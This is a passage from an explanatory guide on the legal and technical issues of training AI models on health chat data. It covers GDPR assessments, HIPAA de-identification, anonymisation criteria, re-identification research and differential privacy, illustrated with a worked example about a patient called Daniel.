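| A description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest | Which chats the company collects, how long it keeps them, who reads them and which models it trains |
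| An assessment of necessity and proportionality | Why invented questions are not enough, and why the company needs each kind of detail |
| An assessment of the risks to people | Reviewers recognising Daniel, a breach of the logs, or the model repeating his details |
| The measures to deal with those risks | The detector's miss rate, the removal of identifiers, memorisation tests and a way for people like Daniel to complain |

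Many companies write these assessments about their users, but for health chats the risks to non-users need at least as much attention, because non-users cannot change any setting. The company should also ask its data protection officer for advice and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people affected. A patient organisation could speak for people like Daniel.

If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the data protection authority before it begins. The authority has up to eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases. That is a long time for a developer that updates its model every month, so it makes sense to assess the whole training programme once instead of each run. Article 35 allows one assessment for similar operations with similar risks, but the company has to review it when the risks change. Switching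 from general training to fine-tuning on patients' questions would change the risks, as would releasing the weights.

A company that fails to carry out a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both limits double for violations of Article 6 or 9. A good assessment does not create a lawful ground, but it requires the company to record which one it relies on.

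### The European Health Data Space

Developers who need real health data will have another option from March 2029, when most of the European Health Data Space's rules on secondary use take effect. The regulation has been in force since March 2025. It will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make them available for certain purposes, including training and testing algorithms in medical devices and AI systems as part of scientific research.

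A developer would apply to a national health data access body and explain what it wants to do. If the body grants a permit, the developer works on the data in a secure computing environment. The data are normally anonymised, unless the developer can show that it needs pseudonymised data. It may not try to identify anyone, or use the data for advertising or for decisions that would harm people, such as raising someone's insurance premium.

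The regulation provides the exception that Article 9 requires, so the developer needs only its own Article 6 ground. Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, although member states may override the opt-out for some public-interest purposes. Daniel could therefore keep his hospital records out of secondary use, but he has less control over his sibling's chat.

Developers may take only non-personal data out of the secure environment, which could create a problem for anyone who wants to train a language model there. A model that can reproduce sentences from patients' notes, as the Yale model did, arguably contains personal data. Before taking it out, the developer would have to show that no one can be identified from its weights. Few developers could show this today for a model tuned for several passes on free-text records.

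The Health Data Space will also be of limited use for obtaining conversations. It covers health records and data from medical devices and wellness apps, among other things. A dedicated health chatbot might count as a wellness app, and its operator might then have to share data with others. The ordinary chat in which Daniel's sibling asked about the seizure medicine would probably not be covered, and the chatbot company would still need both permissions to train on it.

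## Removing identities from conversations before training

HIPAA and the GDPR do not apply to information that no longer identifies anyone, so a company without permission or a lawful ground for training on health chats can try to remove the identities first. However, a chat that meets HIPAA's standard for removing them can still be personal data under the GDPR.

### HIPAA's two methods

Section 164.514(b) of the Privacy Rule (eCFR, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*) sets out two methods of de-identification, which HHS calls Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

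Under Safe Harbor, the organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier. They include names, places smaller than a state, dates more specific than a year, ages over 89, contact details, IP addresses, full-face photographs, and the numbers on accounts, medical records and licences. The list also covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. It applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient.

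The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. HHS interprets this narrowly, as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital has actual knowledge if it knows that a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university, or that the researcher receiving the data has a relative in it and would recognise the case. Having read studies about re-identifying health data is not enough on its own.

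Expert Determination relies on an expert's judgment instead of a list of identifiers to remove. Someone with suitable statistical experience must determine that there is only a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. Some experts certify a dataset only for a limited period, because technology and the available information change.

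An expert looks at how much a detail narrows down who the person could be, and whether it also appears elsewhere with a name. HHS cites an estimate that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together are unique for more than half of US residents. With only the year of birth and the first three digits of the ZIP code, the figure falls to about 0.04%. The expert can recommend dropping a detail, making it vaguer or changing it slightly, until each record fits at least a chosen number of people, k. HHS doesn't prescribe a value for k.

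HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk. Once the data meet either standard, a vendor whose contract lets it de-identify chats can train on them without further permission under the Privacy Rule.

### Daniel's message under Safe Harbor

| Detail in the message | Under Safe Harbor | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "My brother" | Stays | A family relationship is not a listed identifier |
| "Daniel" | Goes | Name |
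| "34" | Stays | Only ages over 89 have to go |
| "chemo", "seizure medicine" | Stay | Health information is not an identifier |
| "the hospital" | Stays | It names nobody, and the list does not cover health care providers |
| "in Millbrook" | Goes | Place smaller than a state |
| "on 3 March" | Goes | Date of the patient's treatment, though the year could stay |

The text left after removing identifying details is still a useful training example: "My brother, 34, starts chemo at the hospital. Can he keep taking his seizure medicine?"

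The vendor also has to remove identifiers from the log entry around the message. Because the sibling is a relative of the patient, the vendor has to remove their name, email address, account number and IP address. It should also remove the time stamp, which would reveal the date chemo starts if the message said "he starts chemo tomorrow". If the sibling had written "Millbrook General", the vendor would have to remove the hospital's name as well, because it contains the town's name.

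The remaining combination of details is rarer than it looks. Ohio has roughly 80,000 men aged 34. If about 60 in every 100,000 are diagnosed with cancer each year, that is 48 men, and perhaps half of them have chemotherapy. About 1% of adults have epilepsy, so the expected number who start chemotherapy that year while taking seizure medicine is about 0.24. The true number is higher, since brain tumours often cause seizures, but it is probably a handful at most. Someone who knew only that the message came from an Ohio hospital would therefore have very few people to search among.

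This does not break the Safe Harbor rule. HHS points out that a distinctive record identifies someone only if it can be linked to a source that contains names. No public register lists people by their cancer treatment and seizure medicine, so a stranger could not identify Daniel. His colleagues might recognise him at once, but the vendor has no direct knowledge that any of them will see the data.

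### Pseudonymised data in the EU

Recital 26 of the GDPR sets a broader test. A person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Replacing names with codes while keeping a way to link the codes to the names is pseudonymisation, which lowers the risk but does not necessarily take the data outside the GDPR.

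The leading case is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on its decision about compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random code that only the Board could match to a person. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The Supervisor found that the Board had breached its duty to inform them, but the EU's General Court annulled the decision.

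The CJEU overturned the General Court's judgment in September 2025 and sent the case back. It agreed with the General Court that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking. They remained personal data for the Board, which held the key. Under the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data also depended on the Board's position when it collected the comments, so it applied even if Deloitte could not identify anyone. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the CJEU interprets those rules and the GDPR in the same way.

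The ruling helps recipients of the data much more than the company that collected it. If the German chatbot company strips the names from its chats but keeps the original logs, it can match any stripped chat to an account by searching for the text. The training copy is therefore still personal data for the company. An independent laboratory that received only the stripped chats might not be subject to the GDPR for them, unless it could identify people in some other way. Under the EDPB's guidance, the GDPR still applies to a contractor that trains a model on the company's instructions, because the test is whether the company can identify people.

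Under HIPAA, a hospital may keep a code that lets it re-identify records, and the data still count as de-identified, as long as the code does not come from information about the patient and the hospital doesn't disclose how it works. Under the GDPR, the same file would be personal data for a German hospital that kept the code.

### The EDPB's three criteria

Deleting the original logs removes the key, but someone may still be able to identify people from the text. The test for this is in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that updates an opinion from 2014. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final text may differ. The draft has three criteria:

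- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of details that belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can connect a record to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person that depends on that person's own data.

Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be, but the company has to investigate further.

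The stripped message about Daniel probably fails the first criterion, because few conversations in any dataset concern a 34-year-old man who is starting chemotherapy and takes seizure medicine. The company would then have to work out who might see the text and what they already know. The EDPB lists friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who may be able to identify someone, and warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It also does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal one.

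In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute deletes the original records, restricts access and concludes that people who know the patients are extremely unlikely ever to see the data. A chatbot company could reasonably argue the same about a training set it keeps on secure servers. The argument is much weaker for a model that repeats its training text to the public, because Daniel's colleagues could use it.

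A dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. If a company handles anonymous and personal data together as one dataset, the EDPB treats the whole dataset as containing personal data, even if only ten people in a million chats are recognisable.

| | HIPAA Safe Harbor | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare combinations of ordinary details | Matter if they amount to a unique characteristic or the organisation knows they identify someone | Matter if anyone could reasonably use them to identify the person |
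| A key that the organisation keeps | Allowed, if the code is random and the organisation protects it | Makes the data personal for the organisation |
| New technology | No duty to check again | Can turn anonymous data back into personal data |

Expert Determination is closer than Safe Harbor to the GDPR's test, since the expert also has to consider what other information is available. But the expert considers only anticipated recipients, while the EDPB's list also includes hackers and rogue employees. A US vendor that certifies its chats under either HIPAA method may not be able to use the same file in Germany.

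The EDPB has also considered search queries, which are very similar to chat logs. The European Commission was deciding how Google must share search data with competitors under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. In a May 2026 letter to the Commission, EDPB chair Talus (2026) enclosed comments noting that the planned anonymisation covered only the person who typed the query. The GDPR would still apply in full to other people's data in the queries. Similarly, detaching the sibling's account from the chat does not anonymise Daniel. The comments also include a warning that measures accepted in that case might not be enough elsewhere.

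Pseudonymisation is still a worthwhile safeguard, and the EDPB adopted separate draft guidelines on it in January 2025 (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025, *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*). The Digital Omnibus is unlikely to make the test much easier to meet, because member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

Anonymising data is itself processing, so the EDPB expects the company to have an Article 6 ground for it and, for health data, an Article 9 exception. It presumes that the earlier ground and exception still apply if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and has the same purpose. Answering the sibling's question and building a training set are hard to describe as one purpose, so a company could anonymise the message about Daniel perfectly and still have had no right to process his health data in that way. An authority would probably be lenient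 if the company anonymised the chat immediately and deleted the original. The EDPB counts this in a company's favour when it weighs legitimate interest.

### Why stories are hard to de-identify

HIPAA and the GDPR apply to free text as well as to databases. HHS requires an organisation to remove a listed identifier wherever it appears, if it is recognisable as one. Under the HHS guidance, for example, an organisation must remove the statement that a patient is the executive vice president of the state university. It may keep the words "Newark, NJ" standing alone in intake notes, because nobody can tell whether they refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor or the site of a car accident.

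People who write to chatbots can reveal who they are through the context they give. A user might write, "I'm the only midwife on the island, and since the ferry accident I can't sleep without tablets." The message contains no name, date or number, but everybody on the island would know who wrote it. The final item on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list of identifiers arguably covers "the only midwife on the island", but software that searches for names and dates will miss it, and a human reviewer who had never heard of the island might too.

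The risk of re-identification grows when a user's conversations are linked over time. Someone may mention their job on Monday, a child's rare condition on Wednesday and a house move a month later. The EDPB counts everything known to relate to one person as a single record, and a record with more information is more likely to be unique. A developer can reduce the risk by cutting the links between a user's conversations before training, so that no record is longer than a single chat, but the model then can't learn from how someone's questions develop over weeks.

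### How well automatic tools work

In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) tested whether adding a language model improves software that finds identifiers in clinical notes. His open-source tool combines fixed patterns for identifiers such as phone numbers, a model trained on clinical notes, and Gemma 4, an open-weight language model from Google that runs on a single graphics card. No text leaves the hospital. If any part fails, the tool returns nothing rather than risk a partly cleaned note.

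The tool was tested on two collections in which realistic fakes replace the real identifiers: intensive-care nursing notes, with 889 identifiers in the test half, and hospital discharge summaries, with 29,023. One setting removes anything that any of the tool's detectors flags. Another leaves out the clinical model to avoid removing too much. The tool was compared with an existing de-identification model from Stanford and Penn.

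| | Nursing notes: identifiers found | Nursing notes: share of flags that were correct | Discharge summaries: identifiers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All detectors | 98.9% | about 54% | 95.3% |
| Without the clinical model | 96.5% | 83.2% | about 94% |
| Stanford/Penn model | 96.1% | about 64% | 73.8% |

The Stanford/Penn model did poorly on discharge summaries almost entirely because of one group of names. Burkin built the summaries by filling in blanks left by an earlier de-identification, and where he could not tell what a blank had contained, he inserted a first name or surname. The Stanford/Penn model found 40.7% of these names, while his tool found 89.2% with all its detectors. All the systems found more than 99% of the other identifiers. Some of the inserted names probably read oddly in context, so the gap may be smaller on real notes.

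In a development test, Burkin also asked the language model to review the items it had flagged and drop any mistakes. The model dropped about a quarter of the real identifiers, and the remaining flags were only slightly more accurate. A developer who adds such a step without measuring its effect could make the results much worse.

Results on one kind of text often don't carry over to another. Burkin cites an earlier test in which a model trained on one set of hospital records found only 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while tools that used dictionaries found 97%. Chats differ from nursing notes at least as much as one hospital's notes differ from another's. The text most like a chat in his study is a public set of 1,051 clinical search queries. His tool and the Stanford/Penn model already scored near the maximum on these during development. But a language model wrote the queries, and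 real users make more spelling mistakes and include more irrelevant detail.

The scores may also be too high, because the annotators who prepare the answer key miss identifiers too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that a language model prompted with knowledge of a particular hospital finds identifiers that neither the software nor the annotators had caught. A hospital should therefore have staff who know the local wards, nicknames and abbreviations check a sample, because an outsider wouldn't know, for example, that "the Annex" is a psychiatric unit.

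### From identifiers to conversations

A tool that finds 99% of identifiers sounds nearly perfect. If a conversation contains five identifiers and the errors are independent, the chance that the tool finds all of them is 0.99 to the power of 5, or 95.1%. At least one remains in 4.9% of conversations, which is 49,000 in every million. The same calculation with Burkin's rates gives:

| Identifiers found | Conversations with at least one left, if each has 5 | If each has 20 |
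| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| 98.9% | 5.4% | 19.8% |
| 96.5% | 16.3% | 51.0% |
| 95.3% | 21.4% | 61.8% |

Real errors are not independent, because a tool that misses an unusual surname once will often miss it each time. The misses therefore cluster in fewer conversations. In the extreme case, where the tool finds either everything or nothing in a conversation, a tool with a 99% detection rate would fail in only 1% of conversations but expose all the identifiers in them. People with unusual names would face most of that risk, and they are also the easiest to identify.

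Replacing identifiers with invented ones hides any that the tool misses better than blanking them out does. If the tool replaces "Daniel" with a blank but misses "Millbrook", a reader can see that the town is real. If it inserts invented names and places throughout, a reader can't tell which ones the tool missed. At a 99% detection rate, only about one name in a hundred would be real. Researchers call this hiding in plain sight. It also helps in training, because most of the names that the model could memorise would be invented.

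The substitutes have to be consistent. If Daniel becomes "Marcus" in one message and "Peter" in the next, the model learns from a conversation that makes no sense. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes an open tool that keeps the same invented details across all of a patient's notes. The gap between two treatments can matter medically, and moving all of a patient's dates by the same number of days preserves it. But HHS doesn't allow parts or derivatives of listed identifiers under Safe Harbor, so it is safer to have an expert approve shifted dates.

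### Re-identification with language models

Language models have made it much easier to work out who wrote or appears in a text. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) had a language model try to match redacted notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to the right patients. They compared three de-identification tools, and the model still re-identified 9% of the notes redacted by the best one.

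Removing identifiers also leaves most of the other personal facts in place. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker a few harmless facts about a person and measured how much more the attacker could learn from the cleaned text. By their measure, a commercial tool from Microsoft Azure for removing identifiers failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical questions.

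Two 2026 papers tested whether language models can identify people from interviews and online posts. Anthropic had published interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li used ordinary AI models with web search to connect 6 of 24 interviews with scientists from that set to specific published work, which in some cases identified the scientist. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues matched pseudonymous online accounts to other profiles of the same person. Their best method found up to 68% of the true matches while keeping 90% of its matches correct, and the best method without a language model found almost none.

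These percentages don't translate directly into a rate for health chats, because scientists publish papers under their own names and people with online profiles leave information that a search can find. Daniel's treatment is nowhere on the web, so an AI agent would have little to match the message against. The attack becomes realistic for people who have written publicly about their illness, and for anyone whose hospital or insurer holds a register to compare with the chats. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) finds that models capable of step-by-step reasoning are better at filling in removed details, but it too tests this on text with plenty of public background, in this case court cases and Wikipedia pages.

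The EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of re-identification, so an assessment from two years ago may no longer hold. A company can test its own data before training by trying to re-identify the people in it. *PrivMeSA* (2026) describes a method a hospital could copy. A language model reads all the messages about a patient and extracts details such as age, vital signs and symptoms. A program then counts how many people in a register of 205,504 emergency patients match those details. If ten or fewer match, the researchers treat the patient as re-identified, a threshold they took from a US government rule against publishing figures for groups smaller than 11. The attack can fail when the model guesses wrong, since one incorrect vital sign can exclude the real patient.

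If the Ohio hospital ran the same test on the stripped message about Daniel, it would almost certainly find fewer than ten matching people. The hospital could then remove his age or change it to "in his thirties", which would make the group about ten times larger but still small. The question is about combining chemotherapy with seizure medicine, and making that vaguer would change what the model learns.

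### Rewriting conversations

A developer can have a language model rewrite the whole conversation instead of deleting words from it. Daniel's message might become "A man in his thirties is about to have chemotherapy and takes medicine for seizures. Should he continue it?" Rewriting can remove details that a search for identifiers misses, such as the midwife's island. In a stricter version, a second model tries to guess who the person is from the rewritten text, and the rewriting is repeated until the guesses fail.

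The rewriting model can also change medical facts. Some older seizure drugs, such as phenytoin, speed up the breakdown of several chemotherapy drugs, while newer ones such as levetiracetam mostly do not. If the model treats the two as interchangeable and swaps them, the stored answer becomes wrong, and the developer trains the assistant on the mistake. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of de-identification with language models, reports that these models can alter clinical facts and that researchers have no standard way to evaluate this.

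Simply deleting what software flags as an identifier can also remove clinical information. For example, a tool might treat "Parkinson" as a surname and delete the diagnosis. *TIDE 2.0* describes a review by physicians in which most of the software's wrongful deletions changed the clinical meaning of the note. With all detectors on, nearly half of what Burkin's tool flagged in the nursing notes was not an identifier.

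Before training, a pharmacist could compare 500 pairs of original and rewritten questions to check whether rewriting has changed the correct answers. If the answer has changed in 10 pairs, the error rate is about 2%, and a training set of 50,000 would contain around 1,000 misleading examples. Developers could also fine-tune one model on the cleaned conversations and another on the rewritten ones, then compare them on the same medical test.

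Writing new questions on the topics people ask about is even safer than rewriting real conversations, because no example corresponds to a real person. But invented questions lack the half-remembered drug names and stray details of real chats. A reasonable compromise is to use invented questions for rare conditions, where rewriting protects people least, and rewritten conversations for common ones.

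Rewritten text is not automatically anonymous under the GDPR. If each rewritten conversation corresponds to one real conversation, it may still contain a person's unusual combination of details in different words, and the EDPB's three criteria apply to it as they do to any other data. The rewriting model also has to process the original conversations, so a hospital that uses an outside company for the rewriting needs a business associate agreement with that company.

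### When a trained model counts as anonymous

If a company trains on chats that are still personal data, the model's weights may contain personal data too. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relationships between pieces of words. The EDPB took a stricter view that December in Opinion 28/2024, concluding that a model trained on personal data can be anonymous but that the company has to show it is.

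Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could obtain personal data about people in the training set, either by extracting it directly from the model or by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must take into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the company selected and cleaned the data, which training methods it used, how it tested the model against attacks, and whether it kept records of these steps. Canary tests would be part of that evidence. Hamburg's argument has some force for facts that a model never repeats, but it is hard to maintain for the model tuned on Yale's hospital records, because that model repeated names and dates from the records.

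The 2026 draft distinguishes leaks from ordinary medical prediction in much the same way as the tests for attribute inference. The EDPB suggests comparing what someone can infer from data that include a person's record with what they can infer without it. If a model trained without the message about Daniel would also guess that he has a brain tumour, the guess does not reveal anything from his data.

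A company can't retrain a large model once for every person in the data, so it would have to rely on samples and on comparisons with similar people outside the training set. That makes it hard to prove that the risk is insignificant for everyone. A company that trains on a hundred million chats might show that a typical user is safe but have no certainty about the few hundred users with the rarest stories.

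Whether a model counts as anonymous may also depend on who has it. An attacker can do less with a chat window than with the weights, and the developer may have the old logs to compare with the outputs. After the Single Resolution Board ruling, the same weights could arguably be anonymous for a hospital that has only restricted access and personal data for the developer. An output filter that blocks names such as "Daniel" and "Millbrook" would support the hospital's case, but it would not help once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone could then run the model without the filter.

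## Training methods that limit what is learned about one person

Besides removing names from the training text, a developer can change the training itself so that the model depends less on any one conversation. One way is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a single record can affect the model. The table orders the main choices roughly by how widely information about one person can spread.

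| Method | What can still leak | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregate statistics only | Details of unusual chats, if the statistics are too exact | The developer has to write its own training examples |
| Ratings without the text | That someone discussed a sensitive topic, if the rating stays linked to an account | Ratings show that an answer failed but not why |
| A separate model for each hospital | Patients' details, to other users of that hospital's model | Each model learns from fewer chats |
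| Federated learning | Details that the shared model memorises | Every hospital needs hardware and staff |
| One shared model with differential privacy | Facts about people who appear in many records | Lower accuracy, especially on rare facts |
| One shared model without it | Whatever the model memorises, to all its users | Nothing beyond ordinary training |

### Aggregate statistics

A developer can use chats only to find which topics the assistant handles badly, then write new training examples on those topics. A person or software still has to read the chats to produce the statistics. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining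 group, and another model removes descriptions that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final groups.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to rich text descriptions. Clio therefore relies on models following instructions to protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. The share fell when Clio analysed more chats.

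Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed. They did link one group of chats to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size. Anthropic considers an attack that manipulates the tool's input possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test such an attack, and that wider access makes an attack more attractive. Their objection is strongest for health chats, because an attack could reveal a named person's diagnosis.

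Published totals can also reveal information about one person. In an example from the EDPB, a company reports that its six engineers together earn €550,000, and another report shows that five of them together earn €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A hospital that published exact weekly counts of rare conditions would have the same problem.

In *Urania*, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present a system in which a language model picks up to five keywords for each chat from a fixed list. The system adds random noise to the keyword counts and group sizes, and a model then writes a description of each group from its most frequent keywords alone. The resulting privacy guarantee does not depend on how well a model follows instructions. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and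 colleagues (2026) applied the system to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images. The noise prevented them from precisely comparing the language of different kinds of request.

Aggregates also hide mistakes. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that badly worded questions put chats in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to notice because nobody could read the chats. A model asked to find a fault in every conversation will find one, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. The developer should test the question first on conversations that staff are allowed to read.

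### Ratings without the text

A vendor can limit collection to the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the version of the assistant, and perhaps a broad topic. These data are enough to compare two versions. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a rise in approval from 70% to 72% takes about 8,000 ratings of each version. The data aren't enough to train a reward model, which also needs the text of the rated replies.

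A rating can still be sensitive. A thumbs-down under "cancer" from the account of Daniel's sibling reveals something about the family. The app can protect ratings by randomising them, sending the true rating with a probability of three in four and the opposite otherwise, so that nobody can be sure what any one user thought. If 60% of the ratings that arrive are positive, the vendor can calculate that about 70% of users were satisfied, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. But the vendor now needs about 38,000 ratings of each version to detect the same improvement.

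Developers who also need the text can apply similar protection during training. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies it to training on preferences, and *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to training on rewards.

### Separate models and federated learning

A vendor can tune a separate model for each hospital, so that nothing from one hospital's chats reaches patients at another. With a common method called LoRA, the vendor trains a small add-on for each hospital and leaves the shared model's weights unchanged, so it does not have to store a complete model for every hospital.

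Other users of the Ohio model could still extract what it has memorised, and people in Millbrook are the most likely to recognise Daniel. Each model also learns from less data. Suppose 40 hospitals have 5,000 chats each, and one chat in 20,000 concerns a particular drug interaction. The combined data would contain about ten examples, but most of the hospitals would have none.

Federated learning trains one shared model without collecting the chats in one place. The vendor sends the current model to every hospital, and each hospital trains it on its own chats and sends back the changes to the weights. The vendor averages the changes, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends out the new version for another round.

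Keeping chats at each hospital and sending the vendor only weight changes limits the damage from a breach at the vendor, but the shared model can still memorise a message about one person, just as if the vendor had collected it. The weight changes can also reveal text from the chats, especially when a hospital computed them from only a few. Encryption can restrict the vendor to the sum of all the hospitals' changes, but it does not alter what the final model retains. Weight changes computed from PHI may also be PHI, so a hospital should have a business associate agreement in place before it sends them. Even with that agreement, the hospital needs permission to help build a product for other hospitals.

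### The definition of differential privacy

Suppose D is a set of chats that includes the message about Daniel, and D′ is the same set without it. A training method M, which must involve some randomness, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if this holds for every such pair and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Adding or removing one record can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The randomised ratings follow the same rule. A satisfied user is three times as likely as a dissatisfied one to produce a positive rating, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

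The next table shows what this means for an attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular record was in the training set, assuming δ is negligible.

| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | Highest justified suspicion after seeing the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 times | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |

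If the hospital that tuned a model on patients with epilepsy kept ε below about 3.9 for each patient, no membership test could flag half of those patients and only 1% of everyone else. At an ε of 2, a test with the same false alarm rate could flag at most 7.4% of the patients.

δ has to be very small. A method that published each chat in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, and with a million chats and a δ of one in a million, it would publish one chat on average. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends a δ well below one divided by the number of people.

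The limit applies to every attack on the model, including attacks not yet invented. It also covers anything made from the model without using the training data again, so a vendor could use a protected model to generate practice conversations and share them. It does not protect the stored logs or prevent correct guesses based on general medical patterns.

### The training algorithm step by step

The usual method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), modifies ordinary training as follows:

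1. The developer draws a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. For each example separately, the software computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how that example would change each weight.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the software shrinks it to C by multiplying it by C / length.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where the developer chooses σ.
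5. It divides by the expected batch size, updates the weights and repeats the process with a new batch.
6. A program called an accountant calculates the total ε from σ, the chance of inclusion, the number of steps and δ. Training stops before the total exceeds the chosen budget.

An unusual message like the one about Daniel tends to produce a large gradient. If the gradient's length is 12 and C is 1, clipping divides the message's influence by 12. Clipping alone would still leave a small, consistent trace, which the noise hides. Each training step adds to the privacy loss. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), which describes training the SwiftKey phone keyboard on users' data, the loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps double it.

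The amount of noise does not depend on the batch size, so the noise has less effect in a larger batch. To train *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with one billion weights, Google used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, 100,000 steps and 2,048 of its AI chips.

Training fewer weights also helps, because the total noise grows with the square root of the number of weights trained. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, trained an add-on of 0.53 million weights for a billion-weight model. This makes the total noise about 43 times smaller than if they had trained every weight.

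### One message, one user or one patient

An ε means little unless the developer states what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and two copies of the same text count as two records. In Google's study of image requests, a record is one conversation, and the total ε is at most 0.04.

For someone with 400 conversations in that dataset, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to ε = 400 × 0.04 = 16, which makes e^ε about 8.9 million. The true leakage is probably far smaller than this bound allows, but the guarantee no longer rules out much.

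To protect a whole user, the developer adds together the gradients from all 400 chats and clips the total to C, so the chats together have no more influence than one chat could have had. A million chats from 20,000 people then count as only 20,000 records, so the noise has a larger effect on the model. Taking at most ten chats from each user reduces this problem, but the ε for a whole user is then ten times the per-chat ε.

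Protecting each user may not protect Daniel, because his sibling, mother and partner might all ask about him from their own accounts. If ε is 2 for each user, the limit for all three together is 6, and e^6 is about 403. To protect Daniel, the company would have to work out that the three accounts mention the same man, which is itself intrusive. A hospital can do this more easily because it already files records by patient. A consumer company would do better to leave out chats about identifiable relatives and use differential privacy to limit what is learned from any its detector misses.

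Repeated mentions may matter less in practice than the formula allows. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With enough noise to keep ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. Mentions by three relatives would be unlikely to make such a model remember Daniel, but a rare drug interaction would be just as hard for it to learn.

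### What the protection costs in accuracy

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, while most developers would apply it only to fine-tuning. Dufour and Duncan fine-tuned a model to assign 50 common diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries and scored it by F1, which combines precision and recall. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in its output. *Fed-XLM-R* combines federated learning with differential privacy to triage mental health messages.

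| Test | ε | With differential privacy | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaultGemma, trivia questions | 2 | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| Dufour and Duncan, diagnosis codes (F1) | 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Dufour and Duncan, diagnosis codes (F1) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
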